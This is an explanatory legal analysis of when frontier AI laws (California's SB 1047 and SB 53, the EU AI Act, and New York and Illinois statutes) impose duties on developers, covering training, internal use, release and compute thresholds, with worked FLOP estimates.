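# Legal obligations triggered by training a frontier AI model and by releasing it

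## The stages of a model's life at which a law can impose duties

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what developers can build at a given time. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have written rules for the companies that train these models, largely because they worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack or escape its developer's control. Every rule has a trigger, the event that brings a legal duty into force. The trigger may be the start of a training run, the developer's expectation that the run will pass a certain size, the company's internal use of the model, or its release to other people.

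A developer may release a model months after training it, or may use it for its own research and never offer it to customers. In the second case, a duty triggered by release never arises, but one triggered by training will have arisen before anyone knew what the model could do. The choice of trigger therefore largely determines what a government learns, and how early, about a withheld model (one that a developer has trained, wholly or partly, but not made generally available).

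### From planning to release

Work on a model starts with a plan for computing power. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts by exposing the model to data. Before training, the developer has to decide how big the model will be, how much data to use, and how many chips to reserve and for how long. At this stage a regulator has no model to test, but the developer already knows roughly how much computation it will pay for.

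The next stage is the large training run, which developers call pre-training. Over weeks or months, it adjusts the model's parameters to fit an enormous and varied body of data, much of it text. Developers save copies of the model along the way, so a usable but unfinished model exists well before the run ends.

Later training, or post-training, makes the pre-trained model usable. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more selective set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the computation spent on fine-tuning at usually around 1% of the pre-training total. It also cites estimates that post-training improvements can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. The 1% figure predates the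 recent growth of reinforcement learning and is probably too low for current models. Post-training also has no natural end, since a developer can return to the same pre-trained model many times and produce a series of products from it. A law that refers to a "new" model therefore has to address whether these later versions count as new. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, treats a "substantially modified version" of an existing model like a new one and leaves large developers to explain how they decide what counts as substantial (text in *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, from AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation).

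Testing overlaps with all of these stages. Developers measure what the model can do and red-team it, meaning they try to provoke harmful behaviour. They can start while pre-training is still running by testing saved copies of the model. Tests give the first direct evidence of a dangerous ability, which developers could previously only forecast.

Internal use, which some sources call internal deployment, is a developer's use of its own model beyond training and testing it. Engineers may have the model write software, run experiments or help build its successor. Outsiders have no access, but a thief could still break into the servers that hold the model's weights. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a model in storage can count as a hazard.

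Many developers then open the model to a few outsiders, such as contracted testers, a government institute or a small group of customers. The purpose of this limited access can determine whether it counts as release. Under SB 53's definition, a developer "deploys" a model when it lets an outsider use, change or copy it, or build it into other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The definition therefore covers giving a model to ten paying customers but not to ten specialist testers.

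General release takes two forms. A developer can offer the model through an interface, meaning an app or a connection for other companies' software, and keep the weights on its own servers. It can then watch how people use the model, alter it or withdraw it. The developer can instead publish the weights for download. Anyone with enough hardware can then run, copy and retrain the model, and the developer cannot recall it. A duty that a company still has time to meet after an interface release may be impossible to meet after it publishes the weights, which is one reason some legislators have wanted duties to begin before release.

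### The parts of a legal rule

Besides naming the event that triggers a rule, a legislature has to say whom the rule binds, what they must do, who checks that they do it, and what happens if they don't comply. SB 53's requirement to publish a "transparency report" is a useful example.

The statute binds a "frontier developer", a person or company that has trained or begun to train a model and has used, or intends to use, more than a set amount of computation to do so. Because intent counts, the statute can cover a company from the start of a training run, before its computation passes the threshold. Deployment triggers the duty to report, and the company must publish certain information about the model on its website before or when it deploys the model. No official has to read or approve the report. The state's Attorney General enforces the statute and can sue for a civil penalty of up to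 $1 million per violation.

A duty's trigger can look strict even when the penalty for breaching the duty is weak or missing. SB 53's penalty clause applies only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a model of the same size must also publish a basic version of the report, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

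Sanctions also differ widely in size. The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation with a chapter on general-purpose models, lets the European Commission evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with revenue of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. California would need to prove several hundred separate violations to reach a similar sum.

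Lawmakers also choose when a duty applies, and some duties must be met before a developer can train or release a model. The most demanding example was SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53. It would have required developers to put safety protocols in place before starting training and to assess risks before releasing a model, according to *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Such a condition is different from a licence, and none of the laws compared here requires a developer to get government permission before it starts training.

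Other duties follow an event. A frontier developer in California has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports come too late to prevent the incident itself, but they may help prevent later ones. Other duties recur on a schedule. For example, large developers must send summaries of risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months.

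The EU's notification rule does not fit neatly into any of these patterns. Under the AI Act, a provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) summarises the Commission's guidance that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching a compute threshold or reasonably foreseeing that it will. The two weeks can therefore start before training does, if the provider can already foresee reaching the threshold.

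A duty can also attach to a model or to a company. The transparency report attaches to a model, so each new model needs its own report, but only if the developer deploys it. SB 53 also requires every large frontier developer to publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risk. That duty attaches to the company and continues whether or not the company deploys any particular model. Illinois has gone further in attaching duties to the company. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state from January 2027 unless it has a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and includes little about what any model can do.

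Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers and not particular models or their uses. This approach has the advantage of covering companies that never release their models. But it needs a test of which companies are large, usually revenue. A well-funded newcomer could train an enormous model before it has sold anything, and California would not class it as a large frontier developer unless it had a high-revenue affiliate.

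### Training compute and why legislators use it

Most of these rules apply only above a compute threshold, an amount of training compute written into the law. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second at full speed, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^26 operations, the figure in most of the US texts, would take about 530,000 chip-weeks, or 50,000 chips running without pause for between ten and eleven weeks. Reaching the EU's main threshold, 10^25, would take a tenth as long. Training would take longer in practice because chips run below full speed, though newer chips are faster.

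Legislators use training compute because a developer can estimate it from its plans before the run begins (the estimation methods are described later, with the notification rules). Developers can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists and count users only after its release, so a law that applies from the start of training has few other quantities to use. Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate, that outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it without seeing trade secrets, and that it rises with cost, which keeps small firms out of scope. Compute also roughly tracks ability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it performs.

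California's SB 53 reflects similar reasoning. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The department must consider to what extent a company can determine, "before beginning to train or deploy" a model, whether the law will cover it, "with an aim toward allowing earlier determinations if possible". It must also favour definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify.

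A government can identify frontier models by benchmarks instead of compute. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, and *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a briefing by the law firm Fenwick, explains that the government will select the models through a classified benchmarking process. A benchmark measures ability more directly than a count of operations does, but it needs a working model, so it can hardly trigger duties at the start of training.

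Opinions differ on which training should count toward a threshold. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that the evidence for scaling laws concerned pre-training, that fine-tuning added little, and that developers repeat fine-tuning too often to keep re-measuring it. Legislators mostly chose to count later training as well. California's total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, and a recital of the EU AI Act also refers to a cumulative amount. As a result, a model can finish pre-training below a threshold and cross it weeks later, perhaps while employees are already using it.

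Even defenders of compute thresholds think they should have only a limited role. Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and would use it as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly assigns separate functions to compute, capability and risk thresholds, and treats none as a substitute for the others. The later discussion of early and late duties covers whether compute is a good trigger.

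### The laws compared

Two of the measures in the table below have been vetoed or revoked. SB 1047 would have covered models whose training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

The EU's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025 and has been enforceable since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A training compute threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. A model that passes 10^25 is presumed to belong to the stricter class of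 models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the 10^25 threshold as under review, so it may change.

Among the states, California came first with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took its final form in March 2026, when the governor signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed with an act signed on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Its framework and audit duties for large developers take effect a year after the rest of the act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Michigan and Massachusetts have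 similar bills, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts as part of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

| Law | Main trigger | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Start of training, with further duties before release | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Ongoing or planned development | More than 10^26 operations | Revoked, January 2025 |
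| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Placing on the EU market; notification on reaching or foreseeing the threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Start of training brings the company in; deployment and internal use bring further duties | More than 10^26 operations; some duties only above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
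| US executive order of June 2026 | Planned release, by voluntary arrangement | Classified benchmark | In force, voluntary |
| New York RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a model in the state | More than 10^26 operations | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developing, deploying or operating a model in the state | More than 10^26 operations; some duties only above $500 million in revenue | In force from January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

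## Duties before training begins: California's vetoed SB 1047

SB 1047 would have imposed more duties at the start of training than any of the laws compared here. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Both houses of the California legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. The final, or enrolled, text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to complete one list of tasks before starting to train a large model, and another before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and testing.

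### Which models the bill covered

The first checkpoint could have worked only if a developer knew before training that the bill applied. Until 2027, the bill would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The developer would have made a reasonable estimate of that cost, using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training.

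A company could check both conditions against its training plan. At full speed, an A100 would take 530,000 weeks, or about 89 million hours, to perform 10^26 operations. The run would cost more than $100 million if the price per chip-hour exceeded about $1.12. If the chips ran at 40% of full speed, the run would take 223 million chip-hours and that threshold would fall to about 45 cents. Because the bill used market prices, a company with its own data centres could not have avoided coverage by citing low internal costs. A fall in prices after training began would not have taken a model out of scope.

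An earlier version of the bill would have been harder to apply. The draft of 8 April 2024 also covered models trained with enough compute to match the expected performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so developers would have had to predict benchmark scores to know whether that test applied. By June, legislators had removed the performance test and added the $100 million condition. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in the newsletter post *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that this "severely weakens" the bill. His criticism was reasonable, because training methods improve and a later model can match an older one with less compute. Developers could have predicted whether the new test covered their models, but it would have missed those that reached the same performance with less compute.

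Fine-tuning could also create a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, and whoever did the fine-tuning became the developer. Someone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Nathan Calvin, who wrote the overview, was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the three advocacy groups that sponsored the bill.

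From 2027, a state agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. In its analysis of the June draft, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that if the computing for a dangerous 10^26 model came to cost less than $100 million, the legislature might have to change the law to cover it.

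The enrolled text also had no rule for a training run that grew beyond its planned size. A developer might plan 9 × 10^25 operations and then decide to continue past 10^26. It would have trained a covered model without completing the tasks the bill required before training.

### What a developer had to do before training

The duties in section 22603(a) were meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime. Other harms of similar severity also counted. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

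A developer's first duty would have been to protect the model against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, using reasonable administrative, technical and physical security measures. These would have had to suit the risks, including attacks by skilled and well-funded adversaries. Requiring them before training makes sense because a thief could steal the first saved copies months before release.

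The bill also required the developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training of the covered model and the operation of every copy and derivative the developer controlled. Before a shutdown, the developer had to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. The developer also had to describe the circumstances that called for a shutdown in its own written protocol, since the bill did not list them.

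The full shutdown requirement did not cover released weights outside the developer's control. Because a developer cannot recall published weights, a duty to be able to shut them down would in practice have banned publication. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had complained that the shutdown rule and liability for other people's uses would make it harder to release models openly. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the definition so that a developer could build the shutdown capability into its hardware without changing the model. For derivatives, the committee's version limited the duty to those under the developer's control, and the enrolled text applied the same limit to the original model.

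In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) assured Representative Zoe Lofgren, a critic of the bill, that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. This exclusion was sensible, but it left the bill with no way to shut down a dangerous model that thousands of people had already downloaded. For such models, the bill relied on the checks developers had to make before release.

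The longest item on the list was a written safety and security protocol. It had to include:

- protections and procedures that would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- requirements objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them
- a testing procedure for the model and its derivatives, with an account of how it dealt with later modifications
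- an explanation of how the tests addressed the possibility that someone could use the model to create another covered model
- the conditions for a full shutdown, and the procedure for changing the protocol
- a detailed description of how the developer would meet its other duties under the bill

The developer would have had to follow the protocol as written, review it every year, and make senior staff responsible for compliance by employees and contractors. Some of this work would have continued after training began, and the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes the whole list as duties "prior to and during training".

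Before training, the developer also had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send it to the state's Attorney General, who could ask for the full version. The developer could remove material only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. After a material change, it had 30 days to publish an update. The Attorney General would therefore have learned how a company planned to manage its risks, but not necessarily when it would start training, because the protocol did not have to give the date or size of any training run.

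The last item required developers to use reasonable care to take any other appropriate measures against critical harm. Calvin explains this as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation, a familiar standard in negligence law. The bill listed factors for judging it, including the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols for similarly powerful models. The comparison would have put pressure on a company that lagged behind its competitors, but it would have been less useful if the whole industry had weak protocols.

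### Companies that rent out computing power

Section 22604 would have applied to operators of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second, roughly the full speed of 320,000 A100 chips. At that rate, a cluster would take a little under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would have had to repeat these checks if the customer used that much computing power again. It would also have had to log the customer's internet addresses, keep its records for seven years, and be able to shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. Fines could have reached $50,000 for a first violation and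 $10 million in total for related violations.

These rules would have created a second record of who was preparing a large training run, independent of the developer's own account. The state would have seen that record only on request. The rules also applied only where there was a customer, so a company that trained models in its own data centres would have had no outside operator to check it.

### The second checkpoint: internal use and release

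Section 22603(b) would have imposed duties on a developer before it used a covered model "for a purpose not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model or to compliance with state or federal law. The same duties would have applied before the developer made the model available for commercial or public use, including foreseeable public use.

A company could therefore have run safety tests on a new model without reaching the second checkpoint, but using the model to write code for the company's products would have reached it. So would using the model to help build its successor, because the exception covered only training and evaluating the model itself. The use also had to be "exclusively" for those purposes, so a developer whose engineers tested a model on real work and then kept the results for a product would have struggled to call the exercise evaluation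 alone.

Before any such use or release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure. It would also have had to take reasonable care to add appropriate safeguards and to make sure that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harms, back to the model.

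Section 22603(c) would have prohibited both release and this wider internal use if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A company that judged its model too dangerous to release would also have had to stop its own engineers from using it this way, unless it could show that internal use was much safer. The developer would have assessed the risk itself, without needing government approval, but the Attorney General could have challenged that assessment in court.

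### Duties for a model that never became available

Several of the bill's duties would have applied whether or not a developer ever released its model. From January 2026, every developer of a covered model would have had to hire an independent auditor each year, publish a redacted version of the audit report, and send that version to the Attorney General.

The bill would also have required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning about them, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. Incidents included the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical controls, and a model acting in ways that no user had requested, but only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. All of these events can happen while a model is still in training.

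Other provisions depended on whether the model became available. A developer had to keep its full protocol, test records and audit reports for as long as the model was "made available for commercial, public, or foreseeably public use plus five years". If the model never became available, the bill set no obvious retention period. A court might have decided that the developer did not have to keep anything, or that it had to keep the documents for five years from a date the bill did not specify. The bill instructed courts to interpret it liberally in light of its purposes, which favours the second reading. The gap would have mattered most after a developer abandoned a model, because while work continued, the developer still had to follow its protocol and show the unredacted documents to its auditor.

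SB 1047 was inconsistent about when developers owed compliance statements. A senior executive would have had to sign a statement describing the harms the model might cause, the result of the risk assessment and how the executive had checked compliance. The first statement was due within 30 days of the model's first release, or of its first use beyond training and evaluation, so internal use was enough to trigger it. But the duty to submit a new statement every year applied only while the model or a derivative remained in "commercial or public use" or available for such use.

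It is unclear whether using a model to write a company's own commercial software counted as commercial use of the model. The drafters used much broader wording for internal use elsewhere in the same section, so they probably meant commercial use more narrowly. On that reading, the Attorney General would have received one statement about a model used only inside the company, and would then have had to rely on the audit reports.

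### Penalties

The largest fines were capped at 10% of the training run's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for any later one, with computing valued at market prices at the time of training. A developer that spent $300 million on computing could therefore have been fined up to $30 million for a first violation and $90 million for a second. A fine based on training cost can be large even for a new company with no revenue.

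Under section 22606, these fines would have applied only to violations that occurred in 2026 or later and that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A developer that began training without any protocol would not have been fined if the omission caused no harm and no imminent danger. The Attorney General could still have asked a court for an injunction, an order to stop or correct the violation.

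According to Calvin, Wiener narrowed the penalties in August to address concerns about premature enforcement. The same amendments removed full shutdown and deletion of the model from the bill's list of remedies. The changes weakened the first checkpoint more than the second, because a missing document is unlikely to harm anyone before a model exists. In most cases, an injunction would have been the main way to enforce the duty to prepare before training.

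### How the drafts changed

The April draft was much stricter about the start of training. It required the developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. One way to do this was to compare the planned model with an existing model that clearly lacked such capabilities or already had a positive determination. The new model had to be no more capable in general and to score lower on the relevant benchmarks.

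A developer that reached a positive determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury. If it later discovered an honest mistake, it could avoid a violation if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but only if it first took precautions much like those in the final bill and no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

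Later amendments made the determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". The developer now had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities, as MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains. In June, the Assembly committee removed both the exemption and the separate instruction not to train when the risk was unreasonable. After that, every developer of a covered model had to take the same precautions, and no clause required a developer that had taken them to call off a training run.

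The rule on internal use also changed. The June amendments required a risk assessment before "using" a covered model at all, which was hard to apply because a developer has to use a model to assess it. The ban on dangerous models was narrower, covering only commercial or public use and availability. The legislation-tracking site Plural Policy carries an official digest from before the August amendments with this narrower wording.

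The broader wording on internal use probably entered the bill with the amendments of 19 August. The California Legislature's comparison of the last two versions shows that the wording was already in the draft of 22 August, and LexBlog reported that the final round of amendments appeared to change only the membership of the bill's oversight board. The broader wording solved the problem with testing and extended the ban to internal use, although Calvin's overview of the August changes does not mention it.

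| Version in 2024 | Rule before training | When the ban on dangerous models applied |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Mandatory safety determination; no training if the risk was unreasonable | Commercial, public or widespread use |
| 5 June | Optional exemption; no training if the risk was unreasonable | Commercial, public or widespread use |
| Committee amendments, June | Same precautions for every covered model | Commercial or public use, or availability for it |
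| Enrolled text, August | Same precautions, with specific tests left until later | Any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, or commercial or public availability |

### Whether a developer can write a safety protocol before the model exists

The clearest objection to pre-training duties concerned the positive safety determination. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers have to train a model to test it, but that the bill would bar them from training it until they had reached a conclusion about its safety. The Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would prevent developers from training frontier models.

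The chamber exaggerated the effect. By the time it made this argument, the exemption was optional, and a developer that did not claim it could go ahead after taking the required precautions. But the objection to the exemption itself was fair, and it applied even more strongly to the instruction not to train when the risk was unreasonable. Both required a judgement about abilities that the developer could not yet measure. The Assembly committee agreed that asking for an assessment of a model "before it exists" was confusing. Its other reason for dropping the exemption was that the bill assumed all models above the threshold were risky, so excusing some of them altogether made little sense.

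Even without the exemption, developers had to list specific tests in their protocols before training. Wiener accepted part of this criticism in August. Calvin explains that testing can be iterative and that developers might not be able to specify their tests at the outset. The final bill therefore required a testing procedure before training, and a record of the specific tests and results before wider use or release. It also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" because, according to Calvin, models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm.

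Lofgren had also objected that the bill referred to testing standards that did not yet exist. Wiener replied that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had just published a detailed draft on managing the misuse of powerful models, and that the largest developers had already promised the White House and an international summit in Seoul that they would do similar testing. He argued that if legislators waited until the standards were completely clear, they would never pass a law. *Setting the Record Straight*, the sponsors' reply to a letter from House Democrats, said that the bill did not make NIST's guidance compulsory. The enrolled text required developers only to consider it.

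The sponsors also gave a reason to start early. Their question-and-answer page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, acknowledged that existing models lacked the extreme capabilities that worried them. But it said that models trained over the next couple of years might have them, so developers should take precautions while training the most advanced models. This argument is strongest for security and shutdown. A developer can restrict access to its servers and prepare to stop a training run without knowing exactly what the model will do, and it needs both abilities most if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

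The protocol is a harder case because the enrolled text still required protections that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care, though the developer could only estimate the model's abilities. To allow for this uncertainty, the text let the developer revise the protocol, subject to publication and an annual review. A developer might therefore have written a vague protocol at first and added the important details only when it was ready to use the model. The annual audit and the requirement for objective, detailed commitments would have limited this risk, but nobody outside the company had to judge the protocol before training began. Overall, the August changes answered most of the objection by making the first checkpoint a test of whether the developer had prepared and leaving the judgement about the model's safety to the second checkpoint.

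### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. He did not object specifically to duties before training.

Newsom's first complaint was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. Wiener had already defended the threshold in an open letter to two of the bill's critics in the technology industry, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He called it a clear way to exclude existing models that, on current evidence, could not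 cause critical harm. Newsom was right that a small model could fall outside the bill, but that is a better argument for adding another test than for exempting the largest models.

Newsom also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. In his view, it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This objection supports imposing duties later, since a developer starting training cannot know where its customers will use the model. But it fits poorly with the harms the bill addressed, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can get it from a general chatbot, whether or not a hospital or bank uses the same model.

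Finally, Newsom wanted regulation to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Wiener called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", as TechRepublic reported in *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose a framework for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53, a Wiener bill that became law the following year.

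## Notifying a government that a training run will cross a compute threshold

Articles 51 and 52 of the EU AI Act require a provider to tell the European Commission how much compute a very large model will use, often before training begins. The notice does not have to include a safety plan. The US federal government began to build a similar reporting system in 2023 and abandoned it in 2025. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training, but not to tell the state how large a run they planned.

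### The EU's presumption above 10^25 operations

Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to that. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 51*).

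A provider can try to rebut the presumption. A model below the threshold may still be covered, because the Commission can designate it on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, but the threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces.

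### Why notice can fall due before training starts

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". The duty can therefore begin before the model meets the requirement. Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains that large training runs take considerable planning and providers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold.

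Neither the article nor the recital expressly mentions notice before training begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that step. The Commission reasons that planning and allocation happen before the large pre-training run, so providers should estimate cumulative compute before starting it. If the estimate meets the threshold, they have at most two weeks to notify. If it does not, they should monitor actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify if the forecast changes. SB 1047 had no such rule for a run that used more compute than planned.

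In the Commission's view, notice may be due once a provider can reasonably foresee that a model is reasonably likely to pass the threshold. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. A provider could argue that planning a training run does not amount to knowing that the model will pass the threshold, since companies shorten and cancel runs. The Commission's reading is persuasive for a company that has already reserved its chips, but less so for one still choosing between several model sizes. The Commission will base its enforcement on that reading in both cases, so a provider that waits to notify is taking a risk.

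Even on this reading, the provider does not have to send the notice before training starts. If it completes its estimate on a Monday and starts training on Tuesday, it could send the notice almost two weeks into the run, although the words "without delay" should discourage this.

### Estimating the compute

Providers may use any method of estimation, and the European Commission describes two. The first uses hardware: multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieve. The second uses the design of the model. For a typical large language model, it is

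training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The six arises because the model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Models that use only some of them need a different calculation.

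Suppose a company plans to train a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is well above the threshold, so the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of making the estimate.

The hardware method shows how much time this gains. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 20,000 of them would pass 10^25 operations on the fifteenth day and finish the run in about 53 days. If the duty arose only when the run crossed the threshold, the Commission might hear nothing until day 29, when more than half the training was done.

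If the company instead trains a model with 100 billion parameters on the same data, the estimate is 9 × 10^24 operations. This is 10% below the threshold, so the company does not have to notify anyone. If it then adds 2 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25, and the model crosses the threshold halfway through this extra training.

The deadline in the second case depends on when the company planned the extra training. If it had intended to do the reinforcement learning from the start, its first estimate should have been 1.1 × 10^25, and notice was due then. If it decided on the reinforcement learning only after pre-training, the two weeks run from when it knew the new total would exceed the threshold.

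The same reasoning applies if the company has already released the model, because the Commission treats everything a provider later does to a model as part of that model's lifecycle. The Act supports this less clearly, because Recital 111 describes cumulative compute as covering methods meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". A provider could cite that phrase against counting training after release.

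A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would be more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

### Uncertain estimates and what counts

An estimate must be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement. The larger model would cross the threshold even if its true total were 30% below the estimate, at about 2.5 × 10^25. For the smaller one, estimated at 9 × 10^24, the true total could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. A provider could therefore conclude in good faith that the model was below the threshold when it was not. The European Commission expects the provider to document its assumptions and uncertainties and to keep monitoring, but does not tell it to notify merely because the top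 of the range is above the threshold.

The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission's examples make this more precise:

| Computation | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
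| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs during reinforcement learning | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No |

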